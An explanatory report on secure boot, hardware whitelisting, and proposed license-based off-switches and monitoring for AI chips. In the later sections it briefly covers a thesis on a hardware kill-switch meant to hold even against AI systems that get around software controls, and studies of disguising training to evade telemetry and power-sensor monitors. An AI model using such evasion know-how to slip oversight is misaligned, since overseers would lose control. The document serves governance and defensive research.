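# Locked chips and hardware whitelisting: whether computing can be controlled by secret keys, and how the right to repair pushes back

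## How can a chip decide which software may run?

A locked chip refuses some or all work unless the machine meets a condition set by someone other than its user. iPhones and games consoles already contain locked chips, which start only software that the maker has approved. The maker marks its approval with a code that only its secret key can produce. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed similar locks for the chips that train and run large AI systems, so that a manufacturer or a government could control who uses them. Meanwhile, the right-to-repair movement has been winning laws that counter this kind of control. It argues that owners and independent shops should get the parts, tools, manuals and software they need for repairs.

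Every lock of this kind starts with firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip before any other program runs. Firmware loads the operating system, which loads the apps, so whoever controls the firmware can control everything above it. Personal computers once ran any start-up program that had the right file format. *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, explains that this openness suited hobbyists and hardware makers. It also suited the writers of bootkits, malicious programs that run before any antivirus software has started. The PC industry added a check on start-up software to its published standard in 2006.

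### Keys and signatures

The check relies on digital signatures. The maker creates a matched pair of numbers called keys. The private key, which must stay secret, makes signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them. A chip that holds only the public key can verify that the maker approved a program, but taking the chip apart does not reveal the private key needed to approve another.

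The US government's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), approves three methods for signing data. The oldest, RSA, is simple enough to work by hand with tiny numbers.

Suppose a maker's program consists of three bytes with the values 12, 7 and 20. The maker first reduces the program to a short number, its digest. Here the digest is the sum of the bytes, 39, divided by 33, keeping only the remainder, which is 6. The maker's private key is the pair (33, 7), so the maker raises 6 to the 7th power and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

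$$6^7 \bmod 33 = 30$$

The number 30 is the signature, and it travels with the program. The chip holds the public key (33, 3) and reverses the calculation:

$$30^3 \bmod 33 = 6$$

The chip also computes the digest of the program it has received and gets 6 again, so it runs the program. If someone changes the middle byte from 7 to 8, the digest becomes 7 but the signature still gives 6, so the chip refuses to run the program.

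A forger would need a signature that yields 7, and making one requires the private key. In this toy version, anyone could work out that key by factoring 33, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes factoring them impractical. The toy digest is also weak because it is a sum, which stays the same if two bytes are swapped. NIST instead requires a hash function, a formula for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

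NIST says the public key need not be secret but must stay intact, because an intruder who could overwrite the chip's copy with his own key could then approve anything. It also expects none of the three methods to withstand a large quantum computer. The US government approved two replacement standards in August 2024, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures*. Switching is harder for chips than for websites, which can change their keys in an afternoon, because whatever designers put into the silicon may have to last ten years.

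### From the silicon upwards

Secure boot is a start-up routine in which each piece of software must pass a signature check before it may run. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* sets out the order on a current iPhone:

1. When the phone gets power, its main processor runs code from the Boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents Apple fixes while the chip is in the factory. Nothing checks this code, because nothing runs before it. It contains Apple's public key.
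2. The Boot ROM code uses that key to check Apple's signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system.
3. iBoot checks the signature on the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it.
4. The kernel checks every app before the app may run.

If iBoot fails its check, the phone enters recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings. The cellular modem and the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects passcodes and encryption keys, each run their own secure boot.

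Only the first link in the chain has to be permanent. Apple can replace everything above the Boot ROM by signing a new version, which is how iPhones get updates. But a mistake in the permanent part stays for the life of the chip. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that engineers keep the read-only code in this open-source security chip design as simple as possible for that reason. The code does a little setup, checks the next stage and hands over control.

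The chain of checks also continues only if each program checks the next one. On a PC, the firmware checks the bootloader, but the bootloader must then check the kernel. The NSA warns that some machines skip checks on familiar components to start faster.

### Fuses and old versions

Read-only memory is the same on every chip of a given design, so chip designers use fuses to store anything that differs between customers or changes after the chip leaves the factory. Each fuse is a tiny element that stores one bit, which the chip can write once and never reset.

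The fuses in Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-center chips, hold a 384-bit hash of the manufacturer's public keys, according to CHIPS Alliance, the industry group behind the design. The full keys can arrive with the firmware, since the chip only needs to hash them and compare the result with the stored hash. Other fuses cancel individual keys, so a manufacturer whose private key has leaked can retire it and switch to a spare. The hash can also cover a key for ML-DSA, one of the signature methods the US approved in 2024 to resist quantum attacks.

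A further group of fuses holds a version number, and the reason is a weakness in signatures themselves. A signature does not expire. If a maker signs some firmware and later finds a hole in it, the faulty version still passes the check, so an attacker can reinstall it and go in through the hole. Rollback protection closes this route. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, the chip burns fuses to record the lowest version it will still accept and rejects anything older. Nobody can unburn a fuse, so the minimum can only rise. (The design also includes one fuse that turns the whole protection off, which manufacturers should burn only on development and factory-test devices.)

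Apple uses a server for the same job. During an update, according to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the iPhone sends Apple a hash of each component to be installed, its unique chip number, and a nonce, which is a random number used once. The server compares the hashes with the versions that Apple currently permits. If they match, it signs the hashes, chip number and nonce together, so the signature can't be used on another phone or saved for a later update. Apple retires an old version by no longer signing it.

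A server can reject outdated software that a counter in the chip would accept. Apple's security guide of January 2026 gives the example of a computer that last updated in security period 1 and has been offline since. Using only its own records, the computer would accept software from period 2 even if the current period were 5, whereas a server with up-to-date records can refuse it. The drawback is that nobody can update a device with Apple-designed silicon without a connection to Apple. The key holder must now approve each installation on each device, and can refuse.

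### Whitelists, blacklists and the iPhone

A whitelist, or allowlist, is a list of what is permitted, and everything else is refused. Ordinary antivirus software instead uses a blacklist, blocking what it can identify as bad and allowing the rest (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015, *Guide to Application Whitelisting*). A whitelist therefore stops a program that nobody has seen before, which a blacklist would allow. This makes whitelists much better against new malware but more of a burden, since somebody has to approve each new program and update. Sedgewick and colleagues thought whitelists most practical on centrally managed machines that do the same work every day, such as a public kiosk that runs only a web browser.

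They also ranked the ways of identifying a program. A file name alone is nearly worthless, because an attacker can give a malicious file any name. Signatures combined with hashes work best. A list of hashes admits only particular programs and goes out of date with the next release, whereas a list of one public key lets the key holder approve any program by signing it, including programs written after the chip was made.

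Secure Boot on PCs uses both kinds of list. It checks a start-up program against a deny list, then an allow list, and refuses any program that appears on neither. The deny list grows as people find flaws in programs with valid signatures, and the NSA reports that some older computers have run out of memory to store it.

The iPhone is the whitelisted device most people know. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* requires all executable code to be signed with an Apple-issued certificate. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or company, so developers can sign with their own private keys once Apple has verified who they are. Even an app that a company writes for its own staff needs Apple's confirmation the first time someone opens it.

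Regulators have loosened this arrangement without removing the list of approved software. According to Apple's *About alternative app distribution*, iPhone users in the European Union, Japan and Brazil may now install apps from rival stores. Brazil joined in June 2026, after Apple reached an agreement with the country's competition authority. But Apple must authorize each rival store there, and every app in any store must first pass an Apple review called Notarization (Apple, 2026). This review is lighter than the App Store's. It checks for malware and fraud but allows some material the App Store bans, such as pornography. Rival stores can choose which apps to sell and set their own prices, but only for apps Apple has already approved.

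### Refusing, stopping and reporting

Secure boot only blocks unapproved software. Once an approved program is running, it can run indefinitely, and nobody outside the machine learns anything about it. The proposals for AI chips call for two more functions.

One method is to stop the chip when its permission lapses. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes doing this with operating licenses, which are signed permissions that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically.

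A chip can also report what software is running, which engineers call attestation. As the chip starts, it takes a hash of each piece of code it loads and stores the results, known as measurements. When an outsider asks for them, the chip signs the measurements with its own private key, which is different from every other chip's, and sends them. The outsider checks the signature and compares the measurements with the hashes of software it considers acceptable. In secure boot, by contrast, the chip uses the maker's public key to check the maker's signature. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra derives the chip's private key from secret random data unique to each chip. Anyone who extracts that data can send false reports in the chip's name.

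A machine can block unapproved software without being able to prove its state to an outsider, which is called attestation. Secure Boot on a PC cannot provide this proof, so a separate component, the Trusted Platform Module, has to record the settings and attest to them. The NSA cautions that some administrators see the module working and wrongly conclude that Secure Boot is on. Attestation doesn't block software by itself, but others can act on the result. Google uses it to check that chips in its data centers have not been compromised, and some online games use the Trusted Platform Module to keep cheats out.

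Attestation often comes with a trusted execution environment, a section of a processor that the hardware seals off so that even the operating system cannot read or alter the work inside. A chip's user could let this section report one fact about a job, such as how much computation it took, without revealing the code or data.

CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features its proposals would need. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that some controls might need only firmware or driver changes, rather than new silicon, if a chip already has secure boot and a trusted execution environment.

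### Who holds the key

The same kind of chip can enforce the manufacturer's choice of software or the owner's. A Mac with an Apple-designed chip starts up much as an iPhone does, with the same kind of Boot ROM and the same chain of checks. But Apple lets the Mac's user choose between three levels of security, and the lowest, Permissive Security, allows the Mac to start an operating system kernel that the user has built. The Mac still checks a signature, but one made with a private key inside that Mac, which Apple calls the Owner Identity Key. Apple keeps some control, because its servers certify the owner's key when someone sets up the Mac, and a Mac that its owner has reported lost may not get the certificate. PC owners can go further and replace the keys that govern the allow and deny lists, though most leave those decisions to Microsoft.

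An iPhone has no such setting. MIT PDOS's *Case study*, a set of university lecture notes on iPhone security, recounts that many owners have wanted to modify the operating system to add features. The start-up check rejects their changes just as it would a thief's.

Whether the buyer of an OpenTitan chip can control which software it runs depends on the version ordered from the factory. Under OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, a buyer can create new keys, have the previous owner or the chip's maker endorse them, and take over the right to sign the chip's software. The manufacturer can also sell the chip in a "Fixed Owner" version, which disables transfers.

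How people judge these locks tends to depend on whose interests they consider. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) presents the Secure Enclave as a lock that puts the customer first, and contrasts it with the Clipper chip, an NSA design with a back door through which officials could access private data. But the report also counts keeping unauthorized applications off the phone among the Secure Enclave's merits, and the customer is the person most likely to want such an application. O'Gara and colleagues observe that, for most of its history, research on chip security has aimed to protect users from people who would steal their data or take over their machines. A chip that enforces a rule about AI must instead withstand its own user, who has physical access to it and unlimited time to attack it.

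## How would a chip that stops without a secret key work?

An owner with physical control of a chip can also block an "off" command, the simplest way to stop it, by unplugging the network cable, filtering incoming traffic or moving the machine to a shielded room. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that supervises it, but notes that the owner could still block any stop signal. It concludes that the only reliable way to stop a chip remotely is to withhold something it needs.

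Off commands can still work where the people running the machines cooperate. US policymakers have recently proposed "AI kill switches". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes these as ranging from disconnecting a single chip to disconnecting a whole data center. In each case, someone with technical control of the equipment has to carry out the order. A smuggler who has shipped chips abroad will not do so, and the authorities may not know where the chips are.

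Designers therefore turn to a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when an expected signal doesn't arrive. The name comes from train controls that apply the brakes if the driver lets go. The owner can no longer keep the chip running by blocking its network connection, because the chip soon stops if it receives no signal.

### The license cycle

The signal is an operating license, the signed permission that CNAS proposed in 2024. The owner must not be able to forge one, and must not be able to record a genuine one and feed it to the chip again and again. A digital signature prevents forgery, and a nonce prevents reuse. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, combines them in a cycle:

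1. The chip generates a nonce, and the owner passes it to the key holder.
2. If the key holder approves, it signs a license for that nonce with its private key and sends the license back.
3. The chip checks the signature with its built-in public key, and checks that the license matches the nonce.
4. If the license is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance, a running total of the work it may still do.
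5. Each operation takes one from the allowance. At zero the chip stops until a new license arrives.

Small numbers show why an old license fails. Suppose the key holder has the toy RSA private key (33, 7), the chip has the public key (33, 3), and the chip generates the nonce 4. The key holder's license is

$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$$

and the chip accepts it, because $16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$. For its next license the chip generates the nonce 9. If the owner offers 16 again, the calculation still gives 4, so the chip refuses. It would accept 15, but finding that number requires the private key.

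Real nonces are far larger, so the same one practically never comes up twice. Petrie suggests 128 bits. He calculates that after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in $10^{25}$. That many licenses would supply a million chips, each with 10,000 separate locks, twice a day for five years.

The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on. To keep an allowance through a power cut, the chip would have to store it in memory that holds its contents without electricity. An owner who could copy that memory while the allowance was full could restore the copy whenever it ran low. Starting from zero prevents this, but every restart erases any remaining allowance, and the chip can do no useful work until it gets a new license.

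The owner carries the messages in both directions but gains nothing by altering them, because the chip would reject the result. The route therefore doesn't need to be secure, or even electronic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for an international "pause button" on AI development, notes that licenses could be delivered on physical media such as a memory stick.

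### A timer for connected devices

Researchers at Microsoft built a working dead man's switch in about 2019, though for a different purpose. In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, Xu, Huber and colleagues wanted to recover large fleets of connected devices, such as traffic cameras and elevator controllers, after hackers had taken them over. Visiting every device would be slow and expensive, and a hacked device can ignore its owner's order to reinstall its software.

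Many small computers already have a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine unless the software keeps resetting the countdown. The timer catches crashes, but malicious software can reset it as easily as legitimate software can. Xu and colleagues' authenticated watchdog timer adds a signature check. The device's start-up code sets a time limit (one day, for example) and gives the timer the public key of the owner's server. No software on the device can then turn the timer off until the next restart.

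To postpone the restart, the software gets a nonce from the timer and sends it to the server with an attestation of the firmware the device is running. If the server approves, it returns a DeferralTicket containing the nonce, a number of seconds and a signature. The timer checks the ticket and adds the seconds to its countdown. The server can also issue a short ticket, which gives the device enough time to finish a job and restart at a convenient moment.

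If no ticket arrives, the timer forces a restart. The device then runs start-up code that hackers can't alter, because a hardware lock blocks changes to it until the next restart. This code checks with the server whether the installed firmware is still acceptable and, if not, installs a new version, so restarting repairs a hacked device.

A dead man's switch cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken connection. Xu and colleagues assumed that attackers could not block the network for long, citing a finding by the security company Symantec that fewer than one percent of network-flooding attacks in the third quarter of 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. For devices that are useful offline, they suggested a safe mode. An elevator, for instance, could keep carrying passengers with its network connection off and try the server again later.

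The team ran the system on three circuit boards priced from about $15 to $240. They built the timer from a separate chip that costs less than $3 in bulk, using 200 lines of code plus a library for checking signatures. A patent titled *Cryptographic hardware watchdog* describes a similar timer. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* re-examines the promise of guaranteed recovery in the Microsoft system, CIDER, and in a successor that runs the timer inside a protected part of the main processor.

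The owner holds the key in this system, and the timer protects the owner from attacks over the network. Xu and colleagues left physical attacks out of their study. On a locked AI chip, an outsider would hold the key, and the lock would have to withstand an owner who can open the machine.

### Offline licensing in firmware

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, named a version for AI chips "offline licensing." The chip stores its license locally, so it can work without a live connection. O'Gara and colleagues divide such a system into three parts: the license, a usage meter, and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out.

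Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version he could, which a manufacturer might add to existing chips with a firmware update. Each license is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example grants $10^{15}$ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

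Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. He only wanted to switch chips on or off, so the meter didn't need to show what kind of work they were doing. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a meter could count, including energy, arithmetic operations and data sent to memory. A chip with several meters could compare them, and Petrie suggests that it discard its remaining allowance if the readings don't match.

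This design can work without nonces. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, it searches its memory for a license with a higher serial number than any it has used. It checks the signature and the chip number, records the serial number as used, and adds the license's cycles to its allowance. If it finds no valid license, it requests one and does not compute.

The chip doesn't have to request a license right when it needs one, so the owner can load several in advance and avoid interruptions. But an owner could also hoard licenses and keep using the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that, before granting more licenses, the regulator require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. Nonces make hoarding harder, because each license works only for a request the chip has already made.

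The firmware design needs hardware that supports secure boot with rollback protection, because otherwise the owner could load firmware that has no lock. It also needs permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite, where the chip can keep its identity number and its record of used licenses.

One-way fuses could store that record, but Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and burned one per license, it could accept a new license only about every 18 days over a five-year life. A chip without suitable memory could generate a nonce and request a license each time it starts, but this would make the system more complicated. Petrie also recommends attestation, duplicate meters and packaging that reveals tampering, but considers them less important.

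Nvidia's public description of its H100, a chip for AI data centers, mentions secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the H100 also has some secure permanent memory, because rollback protection needs it, but he could not tell how much was free. In 2024 he roughly estimated that engineers could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. He expected a more secure hardware version to take two to four years.

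This faster approach is less secure, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware and only the manufacturer's signature protects the firmware from changes. Anyone with the manufacturer's private key could therefore sign a version with no lock, without needing the regulator's key.

Another difficulty is that owners of chips already in use would have to install an update that restricts those chips. Petrie suggests that governments compel them to do so if they can. Otherwise, governments could offer easier approval of future chip purchases to owners who install the update, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Attestation would then show whether an owner had installed the update and burned the fuses that prevent older firmware from running.

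### Thousands of switches on one chip

A firmware lock might fail completely if an attacker bypassed a single check. Petrie's 2025 design would instead build thousands of small security blocks into the chip's circuitry. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance, and goes through the license cycle independently.

Each block also does a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work. One block might do addition, while another might route data, sending it left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When a block's allowance runs out, its work stops and the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits beside them, though nobody has yet tested this on a real chip.

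Each block has the key holder's public key fixed in its wiring and contains no secrets. A small controller elsewhere on the chip could collect the nonces and distribute the licenses. The controller would need little protection, because each block checks its own license and treats everything outside itself as untrusted.

The signature checker takes up most of a block. Engineers have built one with just under 9,000 gates, the simple circuits that carry out logical steps such as AND and OR. At about four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. The random number generator can be tiny, and he cites a design that needs only 70 transistors. For 10,000 blocks, the total is

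$$10{,}000 \times 40{,}000 = 400{,}000{,}000$$

transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip that size.

Adding the blocks would be harder than that figure suggests. Chip designers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits among parts whose signals must arrive on time, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate customers from using their chips. Manufacturers would also have to agree to include them.

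The nonces also have to leave the data center, which may worry operators who keep their data centers off the internet for security, because random numbers are a good place to hide stolen data. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, although 10,000 nonces of 128 bits each would come to 160 kilobytes.

A dead man's switch also makes losing a key dangerous. If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, nobody could sign another license, and all the chips that depended on it would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. An attacker who stole the key could issue unlimited licenses, so he also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign together.

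### A lock without cryptography

All of this relies on signatures that nobody can forge, and a large quantum computer might break the kind in Petrie's main design. He therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on the same chip, so that one discovery would not unlock them all. Some blocks could use signatures that resist quantum computers. Others could share a secret key with the key holder, although an attacker might then be able to extract the key from the block.

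Random number generators can also fail or be biased by an attacker. To avoid relying on one, a block could form its nonce from its own identity number and a count of the licenses it has used. The block would record each license by permanently writing one bit. About 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years.

The most unusual variant uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves a trusted factory, the manufacturer writes 10,000 secret bits into each block, and the key holder keeps a copy. To request a license, the block picks 50 of the 10,000 positions at random. The license consists of the bits at those positions, which only the key holder should know.

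The weakness is that each license passes through the owner's hands and gives away up to 50 bits. Petrie assumes monthly licenses plus a few extra for restarts, or roughly 100 licenses in five years. In the worst case, these reveal 5,000 bits, half of the secret. An attacker facing a new request would then know about 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which could take as many as

$$2^{25} = 33{,}554{,}432$$

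tries. Petrie adds a delay that limits the attacker to one guess per second. At that rate, the guesses would take about 388 days.

The protection weakens as the chip ages. On the first day, the attacker knows none of the bits and faces $2^{50}$ combinations, which would take about 36 million years to try. With a license every day, the owner could learn all 10,000 bits in as little as 200 days, so Petrie makes the licenses for these blocks monthly. Each restart also uses up some of the secret, because the allowance returns to zero and the block needs another license.

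### How long should a license last?

When a key holder stops issuing licenses, a chip keeps running until its current allowance runs out. A shorter license therefore gives the key holder quicker control, but it requires more renewals and makes a network failure more disruptive. O'Gara and colleagues leave the best license length open.

The proposals differ widely in how long a chip can run before its permission must be renewed. Xu and colleagues give one day as an example for connected devices. For most of his security blocks, Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that if a data center's connection failed, its staff would have time to send the nonces by satellite or carry them out on a storage device. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the supervising processor in their design block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months. The authorities could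 shorten or lengthen the interval as circumstances changed.

In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster, a physicist and member of the US House of Representatives, described a chip that checks for a valid license each time it starts and does not start without one. He has suggested that each license last six months. He also sees renewal as a chance to enforce other rules. If companies with large numbers of chips had to report how they used them, officials could raise a missing report when the license came up for renewal. His bill would have the government study such licenses but would not require them.

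A license that expires on a date needs a trustworthy clock. Foster says this could be an internet time service or a timer inside the chip's own module, and that Nvidia's modules already contain a suitable timer. A license that counts operations or clock cycles doesn't depend on the date, and it is used up only while the chip is in use. A dated license can survive a restart, unlike an allowance in Petrie's designs, but its clock must stay accurate while the power is off, and the owner must not be able to set it back.

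Foster's version also needs a secure boot that nobody can skip, because the license check is part of starting up. He found Nvidia's public documents unclear about whether its chips have a debugging mode that bypasses secure boot, and he said exported chips could not be allowed to have one. If the chip checks its license only at start-up, a machine that never restarts could keep working long after the license expired, unless the chip also had a timer to force a restart.

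A chip without a license could keep working in a limited way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal under which the chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues propose permanently allowing certain uses. A chip with an expired license could still work in a group too small to do anything very dangerous, or run programs that the authorities had approved in advance. This would limit the key holder's power over owners. But a mistake in the permanent rules might be impossible to correct, because an owner who benefited from it could refuse the update.

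### From paper to silicon

Petrie's 2025 design exists only as a paper. It draws on circuits that other engineers have published, but nobody appears to have since made a chip with the security blocks or published a working prototype. Ansari's April 2026 survey classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis from the same month, is the closest thing to a prototype. Forzani designed a circuit that shuts down or slows a graphics chip when it receives an authenticated 64-byte message. He added the circuit to two graphics-chip designs and tested it in the code from which engineers produce the physical layout. It accepted genuine messages and rejected replayed ones. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a graphics chip's area, and it took about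 1,376 clock cycles to check a message, or roughly a microsecond on a modern chip.

Those results suggest that checking messages on a chip can be fast and need few resources, but Forzani's circuit keeps the chip running unless it receives an off command. The thesis is mainly about AI systems that might get around software controls, so the circuit reads its messages from the chip's memory traffic, hidden from the operating system and the AI model. Forzani also tried hiding the messages in ordinary-looking sentences, but statistical tests could detect those sentences, so an owner could filter them out.

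Intel On Demand, the one commercial precedent for licensing parts of a chip, let buyers of certain server processors pay to unlock built-in features, such as circuits that speed up compression and encryption. O'Gara and colleagues cite it, as does Ansari. But Killian reports in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* that Intel seems to have dropped the program. The company archived the project's public code in November 2025, and its newer server chips don't include the feature. Killian's explanation is that customers dislike paying extra to use hardware they have already bought.

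CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure controls of this kind, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. If the companies began at the end of 2026, chips with such locks would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

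## Can a chip tell permitted programs from forbidden ones?

An operating license lets a chip run for a limited time but does not control what it runs. A data center with a valid license could use its chips to forecast the weather or to train an AI model the key holder would have forbidden. To control what the chips run, the key holder would have to approve programs, AI models or whole jobs, and the chips would have to block everything else.

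### Levels of approval

The key holder could set the whitelist at several levels. A driver is the software the operating system uses to send work to a chip. An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Training adjusts the weights, and inference runs the finished model.

| What the key holder signs | What the chip would refuse | What would still get through |
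|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Firmware with the license check or meter removed | Any program |
| Driver | Altered drivers | Any program that uses an approved driver |
| Program | Software the key holder has never seen | New scripts run by an approved program |
| AI model | Unknown models and altered copies of approved ones | Harmful requests to an approved model |
| Whole job (program, model, data and settings) | Any departure from the approved job | Harm that the key holder failed to foresee |

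Control at the driver level requires little understanding of what the chip is doing. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, proposes that GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI work, accept only signed drivers and stop working unless they regularly receive a "green light" from a regulator. The regulator would withhold it from owners who could not document where their chips came from or who refused an inspection. Inspectors would visit the data center to see what the owner was doing. The author would mostly leave small owners alone, since a company with 16 H100s poses far less risk than one with 140,000.

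One reader replied that this would disable systems that must stay off the internet, such as those handling classified data, and would give whoever controlled the signal a kill switch over critical infrastructure. The reader compared the idea to the Clipper chip. The author answered that staff could carry the tokens to an isolated machine, and that consumers would never have to deal with the system. Another reader suggested limiting the memory of consumer graphics cards, with a new limit each year. The author expected manufacturers to redesign their cards to fall just under any such limit without losing AI performance.

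A second LessWrong post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that GPUs refuse to load any model without a safety certificate. Its author worries about models that anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, and compares the certificates to those websites use to show that they encrypt their visitors' data. The author notes that the comparison is weak because nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is safe, whereas experts know how to test encryption.

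As a fallback, the certificate could show only that a model is the developer's original. The GPU would then reject copies retrained to remove the safeguards, but also harmless versions made by researchers and hobbyists. To avoid blocking the harmless versions, the author would require certificates only for the most powerful models. But the chip would have to identify which uncertified files are powerful models, which is hard because a file of weights is a long list of numbers, much like the data for a weather simulation.

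The author would put the check for permitted programs in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. A reader preferred to build it into the chip, as Apple does, but cautioned that Nvidia's attestation has been tested much less than Apple's. The author had built a proof of concept on AMD processors before writing the post, but thought the bigger open questions were economic, such as why Nvidia would agree to restrict what its customers run.

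### Programs that run other programs

Even approving each program individually would not control everything a chip runs, because some programs run other programs. Most AI developers write in Python, and a program called an interpreter reads each Python script and carries out its instructions. A signature check would cover the interpreter but not the script, which is a text file the interpreter opens. A key holder who approves the interpreter has in effect approved every script anyone could write for it.

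In an AI data center, the interpreter runs on an ordinary processor, which sends the AI chip a stream of small programs called kernels. Each kernel does one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Making the AI chip run only signed kernels would restrict its users very little. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that AI chips need relatively few kinds of operation. Developers can build a permitted model and a forbidden one from the same kernels by calling them in a different order.

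Compilers pose a similar problem. A compiler turns source code into a new program, and AI software often compiles new kernels while a job is running. If the chip accepts anything an approved compiler produces, the whitelist no longer restricts much. Otherwise, the key holder has to sign every new kernel.

An attacker might misuse even a fixed set of kernels by combining them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protecting AI models from theft, requires signatures on all code that runs on the chips holding a model's weights. It also considers an attacker who has taken over the host computer and combines small, individually harmless operations to smuggle out secrets. It suggests using firmware that allows operations only in an approved sequence, or larger kernels that combine several operations and that reviewers have checked as a whole.

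### Fifty edits a day

Suppose a researcher raises a training script's learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, from 0.001 to 0.002. Only one byte of the file changes, but the old signature no longer matches. The chip treats the script as a new, unapproved program, and the failed signature doesn't show whether the edit was trivial.

If the team edits its code 50 times a day for 250 working days, it needs

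$$50 \times 250 = 12{,}500$$

approvals a year. A reviewer who spent an hour on each would face 50 hours of work a day, so this one team would occupy more than six full-time reviewers. An automatic check that took ten minutes would still add up to more than eight hours of waiting a day.

The team could sign its own edits, as Apple's registered developers do. The signature would identify who wrote the program, but nobody outside the team would have checked the program. Or the team could move the learning rate into a settings file that needs no signature. This would avoid most of the approvals, but the file can also set the size of the model, the length of the training run and the data it uses. An approved training program can produce a forbidden model if someone gives it different data.

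Petrie and Aarne suggest a stricter version of the settings file. Developers could use the chip only through a framework with a limited set of commands, and would have to declare facts such as the model's size in advance. The framework could then refuse a model above the permitted size, whatever the rest of the script contained. Developers would have to adapt their methods to the framework. Building it from existing tools such as PyTorch, a popular AI programming library, would save time but might leave security holes, because PyTorch was not designed to withstand hostile users.

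### The same arithmetic

Suppose a chip calculates

$$2 \times 5 + 3 \times 4 = 22.$$

A chip could perform the same operations on the same numbers to compute part of the lighting in a video game or a small step toward the next word in a chatbot's reply. Nothing in the numbers or operations indicates what they are for.

Larger computations have more recognizable patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Training is hard to hide because the step that works out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model. The software was less accurate on new ways of disguising training, with accuracy of 43% to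 87% on the hardest ones. It also flagged about 3% of other jobs as training.

An owner who controls the machine's software could also replay readings from a permitted job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The best disguise trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed this with ordinary inference. Their improved detector caught it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once they added a check for a brief dip in power as the weights changed. They tested only one GPU, and a regulator would need access to the building to install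 and protect such sensors.

If a chip could reliably recognize AI work, it could restrict only that work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for chips that slow AI down when necessary, because a complete shutdown would disrupt unrelated jobs on the same system.

But neither study's method can show what a model is for. O'Gara and colleagues treat more detailed questions, such as whether the training data includes material on building weapons, as a separate task with its own technical requirements. Even full access to the code and data would not settle every case. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses. The computation can be the same whether the user plans to repair the weaknesses or exploit them, and the difference appears only in what the user does afterwards.

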